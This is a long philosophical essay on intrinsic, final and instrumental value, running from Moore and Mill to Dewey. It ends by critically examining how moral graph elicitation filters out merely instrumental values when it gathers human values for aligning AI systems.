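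The proposal works well for persons but less well for artefacts. The value of artefacts seems to come in amounts, as Moorean value does, since Lincoln's pen is more precious than the blotter he used. But like dignity, it calls for preservation rather than making more. In 2019 Tucker used this difficulty against conditionalists, who would need to recognise one kind of value for persons and another for artefacts. Bradford reaches a similar division without treating it as a problem. She expects the irreplaceable value of persons to differ from that of paintings, because persons' value seems to be the same for everyone and does not depend on anyone's particular history.

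### What can have value, and what depends on the answer

Even philosophers who think that only states of affairs have value disagree about what states of affairs are. Many follow Chisholm in treating them as abstract objects that exist necessarily, whether or not they obtain. On that view, the state of Lucy's being pleased exists even in a world where Lucy was never born. Tucker (2024) objects that nothing anyone has lived through could then be good. An abstract state can represent Lucy's pleasure, but a representation can't be what is good about her afternoon. He thinks that only facts have value, and he takes facts to be concrete and made up of actual things and their features.

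Chisholm's view has an advantage when we compare two possible outcomes, because we seem to give a value to both even though at most one will ever be a fact. Tucker answers that we can ask how good each outcome would be if it came about.

Whether the value of Lincoln's pen is intrinsic depends on whether the pen or a fact about it has that value. The signing is external to the pen but part of the fact, so the value is extrinsic if the pen has it and intrinsic if the fact does. Even this difference may be smaller than it looks. Tucker mentions that philosophers sometimes distinguish a bare object from the object together with all its properties, and that an object in the fuller sense may just be a collection of facts. If "the pen" means the pen together with its history, both sides could say that the pen is good.

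Followers of Moore who hold that facts, rather than things, have final value must say which fact is good and explain why people who treasure a thing so rarely seem to be thinking of that fact. They must also explain attitudes directed at things, such as love and admiration, either as responses to facts or as something other than responses to final value. Conditionalists must allow that promoting what is good isn't the only fitting response to it, and they need a rule against double-counting the value of a thing and the value of its existence. If they want to count the pen and the dress as finally valuable, and not just the wilderness, they must also accept that some final value comes from the value of something else.

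Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about what has the value. If we assign the value to the fact that a stamp is rare, rather than to the stamp, we can still ask whether rarity adds any value. Nor does assigning value to facts settle whether people who feel nothing for a relic should protect it.

The disagreement also makes little difference to the recipe book's owner, since neither side would advise him to throw the book away after typing out the recipes. A conditionalist would say that he is right to treasure the book for its own sake, while a follower of Ross would say that the good thing is the survival of a book his grandmother wrote.

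## Instrumental value and other kinds of derived value

A thing can be good because of something else without helping to bring that other thing about. Yet people in the dispute over pens, dresses and wildernesses often argue as if a good thing must be good either for its own sake or as a means.

Ben Bradley, whom Tucker quotes, says that we can fully explain merely instrumental value by citing the value of another thing and "telling a story about how the two things are related". For a means, the relation is causal. In *Extrinsic Value* (1998), Bradley argues that the two things can be related in other ways too, so there are several kinds of derived value.

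### Parts, signs, opportunities and objects of appreciation

A thing has contributory value if it is good as a part of a valuable whole. The slow movement of a sonata has contributory value as part of a good performance, whereas the piano tuner's work has instrumental value because it helps to cause the performance.

The value that a part adds to a whole can differ from the value it has alone. Chisholm compared seeing a beautiful painting and then hearing beautiful music with seeing the painting and then an exact copy of it. Suppose that seeing the painting, hearing the music and seeing the copy are each worth 5 alone. The painting and the music together might be worth 13 because of their variety, and the painting and the copy only 10. The music then adds 8 and the copy adds 5, though they are equally good alone.

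Bradley suggests that rare species may have contributory value because each one makes the natural world more diverse. This would explain why losing the last few hundred animals of one species matters more than losing a few hundred pigeons, without implying that rarity makes any single animal better.

Something can also be good as a sign, which philosophers call signatory value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test whose results show that a patient is healthy. The results are good news, but they don't make him healthy. Tenen mentions the canary that miners once kept to show that the air was safe. Signs often have instrumental value too, since a good test result relieves worry and a canary's collapse gives miners time to leave. A forged test result might relieve the patient's worry just as well, but it has no signatory value, because it doesn't indicate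 anything about his health.

An opportunity can be good even if nobody uses it. Suppose Anna lends her house to a struggling artist while she spends a year abroad. He could paint masterpieces there, but he wastes the year. The loan is not a means to anything good, yet we may still want to call it good because of the chance it gives him. We could measure this value as an expected value. If there is a one in ten chance of paintings worth 50, the opportunity is worth 5 when Anna offers it.

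The American philosopher C. I. Lewis used "inherent value" in 1946 for the value an object has because appreciating it would be good. The *Mona Lisa* would have inherent value even in a cellar that nobody ever opened. A drug that gave people the same experience would be a means to that experience, but they would not be appreciating the drug. According to the encyclopedia, the term is confusing because "inherent" sounds like "intrinsic", while Lewis's inherent value is extrinsic. Korsgaard would probably say that Lewis undervalues the painting, which she thinks can be good as an end.

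Tucker uses kinds of value like these to criticise a common argument for conditionalism. Its defenders show that people do not value Diana's dress merely as a means, and infer that people value it as an end. Tucker objects that there are other options, including signatory value and expected value. Tenen avoids the problem by contrasting valuing a thing for its own sake with valuing it for the sake of anything else, whether as a cause, a part or a sign. He assumes that there is no third option, though he admits that this is controversial. Even if he is right, someone who wants to show that the dress has final value must rule out more than its usefulness, because people may value it only for what it represents.

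An owner may refuse to accept a replacement for something even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. Tenen imagines that Candace loses a ring that her partner's grandmother had given to her partner. Candace values the ring only for her partner's sake, because it makes her partner feel connected with the past, but she wouldn't accept another ring in its place.

### How much good a means does

Suppose Tom lends his brother money for a motorbike. His brother gets enjoyment worth 10 from riding it, but then has a crash whose pain is worth −15. Philosophers disagree about whether to call the loan instrumentally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three views, which we can call the separate, total and comparative definitions:

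- On the separate definition, the loan is instrumentally good because of the enjoyment and instrumentally bad because of the crash.
- On the total definition, it is instrumentally good only if its effects are good taken together. They add up to −5, so it is instrumentally bad.
- On the comparative definition, which the encyclopedia associates with Bradley, what the loan prevented also matters.

A simple version of the comparative definition subtracts the final value there would have been without the act from the final value there is with it, leaving aside any final value in the act itself:

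Instrumental value of A = V(with A) − V(without A)

If Tom had refused, his brother might have bought an older bike with bad brakes. Suppose he would have enjoyed riding it just as much but had a crash worth −35. The total would have been −25, so the loan's instrumental value is −5 − (−25), or 20.

To illustrate the differences, suppose that an aspirin stops a headache, that the rest of the headache would have been worth −8, and that taking the aspirin has no effects that are good or bad in themselves.

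| Definition | Tom's loan | The aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Good because of the enjoyment (10), bad because of the crash (−15) | Neither good nor bad |
| Total | Bad (−5) | Neither good nor bad (0) |
| Comparative | Good (20) | Good (8) |

The aspirin is a problem for the separate and total definitions because its usefulness lies in stopping pain. Counting freedom from pain as one of its effects doesn't solve this, since being free of pain may be neutral, in which case it adds no value.

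However, the comparative definition has a problem with substitutes. Suppose that if the patient hadn't taken the aspirin, her husband would have given her another painkiller that worked just as fast. She would have been free of pain either way, so on this definition the aspirin's instrumental value is 0, even though it stopped her headache. A defender can accept this, because the aspirin made no difference to the outcome. But someone who asks whether aspirin is any good for headaches usually wants to know what it does, not whether another painkiller was available. More than one definition may be acceptable, as long as the writer makes clear which question they are answering.

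### Whether instrumental value is a kind of value

A woman writes a letter to order seeds, plants the seeds to grow flowers, and enjoys the flowers. If she had been able to order the seeds by telephone instead, the world would have contained just as much value without the letter. The encyclopedia uses such shortcuts to explain why derived value adds nothing to the total value in the world. According to the encyclopedia, we can still properly call the letter good, since it can be good in some sense even though its goodness depends on the goodness of something else.

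Rønnow-Rasmussen (2002), in *Instrumental value*, distinguishes two senses of "instrumental value". In the weak sense, a spade has instrumental value if it is conducive to something with final value, such as the enjoyment of a garden. This describes what the spade does but doesn't imply that the spade itself has any value. In the strong sense, the spade has a value of its own, but only if it is conducive to something with final value. Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that if instrumental value is a kind of value at all, it must be a kind of extrinsic *final* value.

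This is surprising, because most philosophers take instrumental and final value to be opposites. Part of the thought is that a thing can help bring about something valuable without being valuable itself. If the spade really has value, we need to say more than that it helps the garden grow. Its usefulness would make it valuable, much as belonging to Diana is supposed to make her dress valuable.

One objection is that most useful things don't seem to be good for their own sakes. A gardener who values her spade only for digging will gladly exchange it for one that digs better, and she doesn't seem to overlook any value in doing so. Treating the spade as good for its own sake also risks counting the garden's value twice. It seems better to say that the spade's value derives from the garden's, and that it need not be final to count as value.

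### Final value that rests on usefulness

Even if most instrumental value is merely derived, a few useful things might have final value because they are useful. Korsgaard said something like this about luxurious instruments. Shelly Kagan's *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998) argues that we should at least be open to the idea that a thing's value as an end sometimes depends partly on its instrumental value. Besides Lincoln's pen, Kagan mentions an elegantly designed racing car and skill in practical arts such as cookery. Someone might admire the car for being well suited to winning races, even if she doesn't care who wins or whether anyone races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of instrumental value final, and calls instrumental value that merely reflects the value of the end nonfinal.

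The difficulty is that some excellent means serve terrible ends. If a thing can be good for its own sake because it suits a purpose well, whatever the value of that purpose, then an ingenious thumbscrew should have some final value. Kagan could reply that only worthwhile purposes count. But then the car's value depends on the value of racing, and Tucker will say that the car's value is derivative, as he says of the pen's.

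Kagan can reply in two ways. He can treat a worthwhile purpose as an enabler, so that the car is good because of how well it does its job, provided the job is worth doing. Or he can deny that final value has to be non-derivative. Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, distinguishes "basic" final value, which a thing has regardless of its connection to other valuable things, from "non-basic" final value, which it has because of such a connection. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Value* (2015), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Value Theory*, similarly separates value that a thing has for its own sake from value that justifies other values and is not justified by any. If these distinctions are sound, the racing car could have non-basic final value.

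It is also hard to tell whether people admire a thing for its usefulness or for its looks. Tenen describes a cyclist who values a bicycle for winning races but also appreciates its sleek, aerodynamic design, which makes it fast. Suppose wind tunnel tests showed that the sleek frame slowed the bicycle down. If he went on admiring it just as much, he must have admired the shape. If he lost interest, its speed mattered to his admiration, though it might have been only a condition for admiring the bicycle and not what he admired about it. Kagan needs cases in which people rightly admire the usefulness itself.

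### Whether instrumental value can be intrinsic

Most philosophers class instrumental value as extrinsic because the value of a means depends on what it brings about. Dale Dorsey argued in 2012 that this is a mistake. On his account, instrumental value is a disposition, like fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and its fragility seems to depend on its internal structure. Similarly, an antidote in a locked cabinet is disposed to save the life of anyone who has swallowed the poison. If that disposition depends only on the antidote's chemistry, then on Dorsey's account the antidote's instrumental value is intrinsic.

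If Dorsey is right, Moore was wrong to identify final value with intrinsic value, because the antidote's value would be intrinsic without being final. This argument against Moore doesn't rely on relics or rare objects.

But an exact duplicate of the antidote, like one of the sharp knife, could be useless in another world. Dorsey could hold that the antidote's chemistry makes it good, and that the laws of nature and the make-up of our bodies are only conditions. Its value would then be intrinsic on the looser definition, though not on Moore's. Dorsey's account fits some other means less well, such as a banknote, whose power to buy things clearly doesn't depend on its paper and ink alone. But Dorsey claims only that instrumental value can *sometimes* be intrinsic.

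Parsons (2016), in *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, uses the example of a piece of chocolate to reach a similar conclusion. The chocolate is good only as a means to pleasure, but it is good because of an intrinsic property, being made of chocolate. Parsons calls it "instrumentally intrinsically valuable". His definition of intrinsic value is looser than Moore's because it requires only one intrinsic property that makes the thing good in some respect.

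Parsons also argues that we need the idea of intrinsic value to talk sensibly about means. Assume that a thing is valuable if it has some property, intrinsic or not, such that it is good that there are things with that property. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. It is good that there are things made of chocolate.
2. Necessarily, there are things made of chocolate if and only if there are things that coexist with chocolate. (Here chocolate counts as coexisting with itself.)
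3. If two properties are linked in this way, and it is good that there are things with one of them, then it is good that there are things with the other.
4. So it is good that there are things that coexist with chocolate.
5. Everything coexists with chocolate, including a bar of carob.
6. So everything is valuable.

Chocolate lovers don't believe that carob is as good as chocolate. Parsons accepts the argument and concludes that, when they call chocolate but not carob valuable, they must mean that chocolate is good because of an intrinsic property. They can't mean that chocolate is good as an end, since they want it for the pleasure of eating it.

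This solution leaves out too much. People also say that a real banknote is valuable and a perfect forgery is not, even though the two have the same intrinsic properties. Parsons himself lists being a dollar note among the extrinsic properties that are good as a means. A simpler way to exclude the carob is to ask what produces the pleasure. Eating chocolate gives people pleasure because of what chocolate is made of, but the carob's coexisting with chocolate doesn't give anyone pleasure.

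### How means become ends

John Stuart Mill held that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), he considered the objection that people also desire virtue and money for their own sakes. He replied that people can come to desire as an end what they first desired as a means. Originally, he wrote, there is nothing more desirable about money than about "any heap of glittering pebbles", because it is worth only what it will buy. But people come to associate money with the satisfactions it brings, until many want to have it more than to spend it. Mill thought the same happens with power and fame.

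Mill gave a similar account of virtue. People first care about it because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, and later they care about it for itself. He claimed that it has then become part of their happiness, and that they no longer desire it merely as a means to happiness. He is using the idea of a part in a whole, so the value he gives to virtue is close to contributory value. (Moral graph elicitation also relies on a contrast between what is part of living well and what is merely useful.)

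Suppose a woman takes up running to lose weight. After a year she has reached her target weight, but she keeps running because she loves it. Her original purpose explains how she came to value running, but it is no longer her reason for doing it. Her case differs from that of the racing car, which its admirers value for its own sake *because* it is useful, since she may no longer care at all whether running is useful.

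Mill's examples show that people's attitudes change, but not that the value of the thing changes too. If a miser loves money for its own sake, we can still say that money is good only for what it buys. Mill also observed that the love of money, power or fame can make a person harmful to others, whereas nothing makes someone a greater blessing to them than a love of virtue for its own sake. So it can be useful for people to value something for its own sake. For example, a shopkeeper who is honest only when it is profitable will cheat when he is sure that nobody will find out, so his customers do better with one who cares about honesty itself.

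It is less clear that Mill can call virtue a part of happiness. If happiness is a collection of pleasures, its parts should be pleasures, and being honest is not a pleasure, even if the shopkeeper enjoys it. Mill says that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because it is pleasant to be conscious of having it, or painful to be conscious of lacking it. But then the pleasure seems to be the part of happiness, and virtue looks like the cause or object of that pleasure. Mill could avoid this by saying that happiness includes the activities people enjoy as well as the enjoyment. That account of happiness seems more plausible, but it gives up the view that only pleasure is good as an end.

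### Doubts about final value

If means can become ends and ends can become means, perhaps we should not expect a fixed list of final goods. The American pragmatist John Dewey took roughly this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pragmatists think that the solution to one problem becomes the source of another, and that what is an end in one context is a means in another. For example, a couple may save for years to buy a house, then find that it serves mainly as a place to raise children and that they have to fix its leaking roof.

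In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey recalls Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and people enjoy the meat so much that they start burning down houses to get more. Dewey uses the story to argue that it is absurd to judge an end without considering the means to it.

Dewey's point is good advice about what to pursue, but it doesn't show that nothing has final value. We can say both that the pleasure of eating roast pork is good for its own sake and that it isn't worth losing a house for. An end in one context may be a means in another, but that doesn't rule out final value either, since many things, such as sight, are good both for their own sake and as means. Dewey's point works better against philosophers who think they can draw up a list of ends once and for all. People often learn what they care about by trying to get it,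 and someone who had never given anything up to get what they wanted might have a poor idea of what was worth having.

In 1965, Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is extrinsic. He denied that a chain of things, each good because of another, must end in something good for its own sake. Earl Conee later took up the question in *Instrumental Value without Intrinsic Value?* (1982), where "intrinsic" has its traditional sense of final.

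Something can seemingly be instrumentally good even if nothing with positive final value ever occurs. The encyclopedia gives the example of an aspirin that prevents a pain in a world where nothing good or bad in itself ever happens. Taking it is good, although nothing good for its own sake follows. This is a problem for anyone who argues from the existence of means to the existence of final goods. But we can explain why taking the aspirin is good only by saying that the pain would have been bad in itself, so we still need the *concept* of final value. Tanner reaches a similar conclusion about the regress argument.

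Beardsley's main argument was that the concept of final value is useless to us. Even if something had final value, he thought, we could not know that it did, so its final value could play no part in our reasoning. The encyclopedia answers that something can have final value even if nobody can know about it, and that the concept is legitimate if it is at least possible for something to have such value. These replies are correct, but they don't fully answer his objection, since a concept can be coherent and still be useless.

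A better reply is that we do need the concept when derived goods conflict. A public health officer can show that clean water is good because it prevents cholera, and she doesn't have to decide whether health is good for its own sake or only because illness hurts. Beardsley seems to be right that in such cases we can reason well about means without identifying what is good for its own sake. But suppose the officer can fund only one of two treatments, and one relieves severe pain while the other gives unconscious patients a few more months of life. She can't choose well between them without asking whether those months would be good for their own sake.

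## How moral graph elicitation excludes instrumental aims

Researchers who want AI systems to act on people's values have to decide which of the things people say should count as values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose leaving out whatever a person cares about only as a means. In their method, moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about their values, and people then judge which values are wiser in which situations. Developers could use the resulting graph to train a model. The method comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, and OpenAI funded the work.

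### What counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues think that earlier attempts to collect values gathered too many other things. For example, people endorsed the statement "The AI should be fun" in Collective Constitutional AI, another method of collecting public views. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer to define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". They credit this definition to the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought of values as a language in which we call one option noble and another mundane.

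Their example is choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend. You want a place that is open and that allows the intimacy you value in a friendship. Both are criteria, but only intimacy counts as a value, because opening hours have no bearing on anything you "uphold, honor, or cherish". An intimate restaurant is also useful because it helps two people talk, but that is not the only reason you look for one.

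The paper describes such criteria as connected with something the chooser finds "intrinsically" beautiful, good or true. According to a footnote, these distinctions are "a bit vague", and a proper defence of the line between intrinsic and instrumental is outside the paper's scope. Since "intrinsic" is contrasted with "instrumental" here, it probably means final value, though whether the interview detects final value is a separate question.

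Klingefjord and colleagues make the definition usable in interviews by asking what people pay attention to. An attentional policy is a criterion that a person regularly attends to when making a certain kind of choice. It is constitutive if the person regards attending to it as part of living well, not merely as useful. A value is then a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

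On this account, two people who say they value honesty may hold different values. Klingefjord gives three examples in a talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* One person notices how a statement feels in the body and whether they can fully endorse it. Another considers whether listeners might take the statement more strongly than intended, and a third looks for rigorous methods to back it up.

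The filter therefore sorts ways of paying attention rather than the things people attend to. Looking for a quiet table may be only a means to a good conversation, while looking out for intimacy is part of how you want to treat your friends.

### From a question to a graph

The method has six steps:

1. The participant picks a scenario, which is a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT.
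2. A chatbot built on GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.
3. From the conversation, the chatbot draws up a list of attentional policies.
4. It checks that these policies are constitutive and not merely instrumental.
5. It turns the list into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and the policies themselves. The participant can ask for changes until the card seems right.
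6. Participants judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser.

Most people don't describe their values as attentional policies, and many begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot usually asks what they pay attention to when they make a choice based on the value they mentioned. It can also ask for a story from their own life or about someone they admire. If they offer a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule makes possible. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the first report on the method, gives the example "Talk to the local religious leader". The reason behind this rule may be that a girl facing a hard decision should have wise mentors.

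Asking what a rule is for resembles the chain of questions that led from groceries to the end of hunger, but the interview can stop earlier. One criterion the paper lists as non-instrumental is whether ChatGPT can help someone find people with more life experience "that can help them get perspective". This wording includes a purpose, since the mentors would be a means for the girl to see her situation more clearly. The criterion can pass the filter only if the participant thinks that looking for such people is itself part of caring for someone well.

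The filter also has to handle aims that an AI system should not adopt. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023), which described the design before the trial, says that "white supremacy" is not a value by its definition, and that the chatbot should look for a more relatable motivation behind it, such as protecting one's community. However, a committed racist might hold white supremacy as an end, in which case the method can't exclude it as merely instrumental and needs another reason to do so.

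The paper devotes one sentence to the fourth step, calling it a "sanity check". It omits the prompts for the interview and the card, referring readers to an open-source repository, so it does not specify what the chatbot should ask at this step.

Before showing a participant a new card, the software looks for an existing card that records the same value. Two cards match only if people following either one would pay attention to exactly the same things. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits.

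In the last step, GPT-4 writes short stories about people who used to choose by one value and now choose by another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If most say the person did, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the situation in which the new value is wiser. Here, one value is wiser than another in a situation if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with other concerns.

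PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, then finds the leading values for each situation. It combines participants' judgements, so if one participant thinks value A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, the first judgement also counts in D's favour.

One of the stories raises a doubt about the filter. A parent moves from a value called "Inspiring Discipline" to one called "Igniting Curiosity", explaining that the underlying reason for instilling discipline was to foster achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be a more powerful driver of both. People give much the same kind of reason for replacing a tool with a better one. If the parent no longer needs discipline once curiosity serves the same purpose, discipline was probably only a means, and the check should have removed it. Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that the parent has discovered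 what mattered all along. That is a plausible account of moral learning, but it implies that a card can pass the check and still record a means.

### Three reasons for paying attention

The filter goes back to a draft by Edelman (2021), *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*. Economists and designers of recommender systems often infer what is good for people from what they choose. Edelman objects that people also choose things because they are misinformed, under pressure or have few options, and proposes to look at what they were attending to before they chose. For example, someone who makes a witty remark to colleagues has chosen it over silence, but we learn more about them from their earlier decision to look out for witty things to say.

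People adopt attentional policies for different reasons, as three cases in the draft illustrate:

- A driver watches the road because she doesn't want to crash.
- An employee is careful with his speech at work because his boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely.
- Someone decides to be more honest with friends. After she opened up to a friend about a struggle, the relationship felt closer and stronger, she found it easier to think of what to say, and the friend was unexpectedly helpful.

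All three people can point to benefits. For the driver and the employee, the benefits show that the policy works. Edelman calls this an instrumental judgement. It is about cause and effect, and could change if the benefits and drawbacks changed. The honest friend makes a constitutive judgement, treating the benefits as evidence that honesty is part of a good friendship. We make this kind of judgement by asking whether friendship without honesty would be impossible, or a lesser thing. Such judgements also save effort, because someone who has decided that honesty is part of friendship doesn't have to work out what it will achieve each time.

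The idea is close to Mill's claim that virtue can become part of a person's happiness. But Edelman also allows a constitutive judgement to be about two things that naturally go together, which makes the contrast less sharp. Exercise and sound sleep, for example, naturally go together because one helps cause the other.

### How to tell which judgement someone has made

Edelman suggests several questions that an interviewer could use to find out why a person has adopted a policy.

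| What the interviewer looks for | Sign of an instrumental policy | Sign of a constitutive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Focused or diffuse reasons | A few reasons, all pointing to one result | Many unconnected reasons, and a sense that there are more to discover |
| Reaction if the benefits were removed | She would attend to something else and feel better off | She would carry on |
| Willingness to hand the task to a clone or a machine | She would count it as a net gain | She would keep the task for herself |
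| Attention while doing it | Partly on whether the policy is working | Wholly on the activity |

The driver's main reason is to stay alive, so she would probably be glad to let a reliable machine watch the road. If the employee discovered that his speech had no effect on whether he kept his job, he could stop worrying about what he says. At present he may be choosing his words with his boss in mind. The honest friend has to imagine that she could magically get the same closeness and help without opening up to anyone. If she would still want to be honest, those benefits were not her only reason. She would also be unlikely to send a clone to confide in her friend.

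Edelman applies the second question to a personal example about hiring. Edelman noticed that one colleague was excited to take part in the same long-term trends, and began to look for this in other teammates. The resulting teams seemed more likely to stay together and had new kinds of conversations. Edelman would still hire this way even if the teams didn't last longer and the conversations never happened.

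According to Edelman, the signs "almost always coincide". The draft gives no figures for this, and the appendix intended for a sample interview has not been written. The signs could conflict. For example, a nurse who counts the swabs after an operation may give the task her full attention, even though she has only one reason for doing it and would welcome a machine that did it better. An interviewer would then have to decide which answer to trust.

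The draft also discusses Janet, who believes in taking responsibility for her family and takes a miserable job because it is the only way her children can eat. Edelman expects that she would have considered a wide variety of options if she had been looking for ways to take responsibility. If she was looking for any job that would feed her family, her search would have been narrower, and the policy behind it would have been instrumental. In that case, her choice reflects a tough situation more than her values.

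This seems a fair reading of why Janet took the job. But even if her search for a wage that feeds her children was instrumental, feeding them may matter to her more than anything else. A record that keeps only her constitutive policies could leave out that search, and a chatbot advising her about work would need to know about it.

Edelman hopes the filter will also be useful for institutions. A scientist's constitutive policies might include intellectual humility and a passionate pursuit of the truth, but not what scientists do merely to get tenure or citations. The draft admits that information about such policies is much harder to verify than a record of what people chose, and that people must be more introspective and articulate to provide it.

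### A simpler question and a checklist

Another, simpler way to sort attentional policies is to ask whether your life would be worse if you never attended to a certain thing. Suppose a shopper choosing breakfast considers what each item costs, how filling it is, how she will feel after eating it and how it tastes. She may decide that her life would be no worse if she never thought about cost or fullness, but that it would be worse if she never noticed how food tasted or made her feel.

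The question is not which criterion most influences a choice. When money is tight, the shopper may choose almost entirely by price, but she could still happily forget about price for ever.

Designers who write values cards by hand can use a checklist with a similar purpose. Several of its items concern a person's reasons for living in a certain way:

- The person does it for broad benefits and because it is directly part of a good life for them, not because of a clear goal or fear, such as making money or being accepted.
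- It isn't a norm that they have internalised.
- It isn't a way of meeting other people's expectations.
- The attentional policies are not just preparation for a meaningful experience. Attending to these things, and choosing by them, feels meaningful in itself.

A guitarist might find it meaningful to listen for the moment when the band starts to play as one, but not to check beforehand that the strings are in tune. The last item would remove only the tuning check.

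The items about norms and expectations exclude more than instrumental aims. Someone who takes off his hat in church may be following a norm he grew up with, without any further aim. The checklist would exclude this, although it isn't instrumental.

Other items concern the wording of the card. The policies should be neither too specific nor too broad, and should describe what to attend to, not what to ignore. One suggestion is to imagine giving the card to a friend who shares the value but hasn't noticed a chance to live by it in the present situation. If the card is clear enough, the friend will see what to look for.

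### The check in an actual interview

The 2024 paper does not specify whether the chatbot's instructions include any of these questions, but it prints one full interview, about the girl considering an abortion. The participant, a Christian, began by saying that the girl would be committing murder. The chatbot asked for a story from her own life, and she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she now thinks about how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said it did.

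It then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which lists four things to attend to: situations where religious beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that align with those beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

None of Edelman's four questions comes up in this conversation. The chatbot asked about a benefit of reading the Bible, but not whether the participant would keep reading it without that benefit. The item about consequences is the most doubtful. If she attends to consequences because she fears punishment, her motive resembles the employee's fear of his boss. If she is thinking of what a person loses by turning away from God, attending to them may be constitutive. One more question might have settled it. The language model may have checked without asking, and we can't tell from a single interview how it treated the other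 participants.

### The first trial

The 2024 paper reports the first trial of the method. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose among three scenarios: the question about abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old son refused to do his homework, and one about the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

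Half of the participants finished within about 15 minutes, and the interview produced a values card for 97% of all participants. After the software merged matching cards, the graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well. When participants saw their own value next to one that others thought wiser and one that others thought less wise, 89% agreed that their value's position was fair.

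These are good results for a short online interview about divisive subjects, but they do not measure whether the filter sorts correctly. If a card wrongly includes a low price among the things someone values, she may well say that the card represents her, because she does care about price. The 97% doesn't show that the filter works either, since a chatbot that skipped the check could bring just as many people to a card.

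The study did not compare the chatbot's sorting of policies with anyone else's, which researchers would need to do to test the filter. Trained interviewers could put the questions about benefits and clones to a sample of participants and sort the same policies. Researchers could then count how many merely instrumental policies the chatbot had kept and how many constitutive ones it had thrown away.

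Participants also judged the process without having used a model trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked. The participant who received the "Religious Adherence" card may be one of those people. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow other religions, and she accepted the card only for fellow Christians, after the chatbot told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users. But the project aimed to create a single model that people of every background could consider wise.

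### A trained model and a wider programme

In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on a new and larger moral graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's list of posts, which runs to February 2026, includes no title about a second trial. The Institute did release a small model, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), which it trained on synthetic conversations rather than interviews with the public. For each question in the training data, it used a series of prompts to identify the user's situation and what it would be wise to attend to. The model marks the parts of its answers that a particular consideration inspired. In an answer about forbidden thrills, for instance, it might mark a sentence about extreme sports with "feelings of being fully alive and present in the moment".

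The developers again wanted only constitutive considerations, but they had no participant to question, so they checked whether someone could conceivably find attending to a consideration meaningful in itself. This test is much easier to satisfy than the original definition. Even cost might pass, because a keen bargain hunter could find meaning in comparing prices, although most shoppers care about cost only as a means.

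In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make moral graph elicitation part of a larger programme to align both AI systems and institutions with what people value. They argue that a list of someone's preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. It can't easily represent that a person values honesty *because* it enables trust, family *as part of* a flourishing life, and health *in order to* be present for her children. "As part of" relates a thing to a larger whole, which suggests contributory value. "Because it enables" and "in order to" relate a thing to its effects, which suggests instrumental value, though the person may also value honesty and health for their own sakes.

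Edelman and colleagues also say that, if values are criteria constitutive of living well, those who collect them should exclude criteria that merely serve a further end, such as acquiring wealth. They cite moral graph elicitation as a method that does this. They describe work of this kind as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and leave open whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations.

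Excluding merely instrumental criteria makes it hard to keep a full record of people's reasons. Suppose a mother looks after her health only so she can be there for her children. The filter would remove her concern for her health, and with it the link between her health and her children. If she also valued health for its own sake, the concern would stay, but a values card has no separate place to record that she values it for her children's sake too. The graph doesn't record this either, because its arrows show only that one value is wiser than another.

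## Which distinction the interview questions detect

Edelman's questions for sorting attentional policies test different things. One is about how many reasons a person has, another is about what she would do without the benefits, and another is about who does the work. The table puts each of them in a form where "yes" is a sign of a constitutive policy. It also includes the simpler question of whether a person's life would be worse if she never attended to the thing. For each question, there is at least one case it might sort wrongly. Edelman's draft does not discuss such cases.

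| Question | What a "yes" shows | What the question tracks | A case it sorts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she have many unconnected reasons? | She isn't relying on a single benefit | One benefit or many | Money passes |
| Would she carry on without the benefits? | Those benefits are not her only reason | Final or merely instrumental value, unless the benefits are also a condition | A nurse's care over records fails |
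| Would she keep the task rather than give it to a clone? | It matters that she does it herself | Whether her own activity is an end | A child's recovery fails |
| Is her attention wholly on the activity? | She isn't checking the results as she goes | Absorption or monitoring | A devoted teacher's explanations fail |
| Would her life be worse if she never attended to it? | Her life needs it in some way | What she needs, as a part or as a means | Watching the road passes |

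### Having many reasons

Suppose a woman looks first at the salary whenever she considers a job. She says that money pays the rent, lets her visit her sister in Canada and would let her leave a bad employer. She could name more uses for it, and she expects to find others. Her reasons are many and unconnected, so her policy looks constitutive, yet she values money only for what she can do with it.

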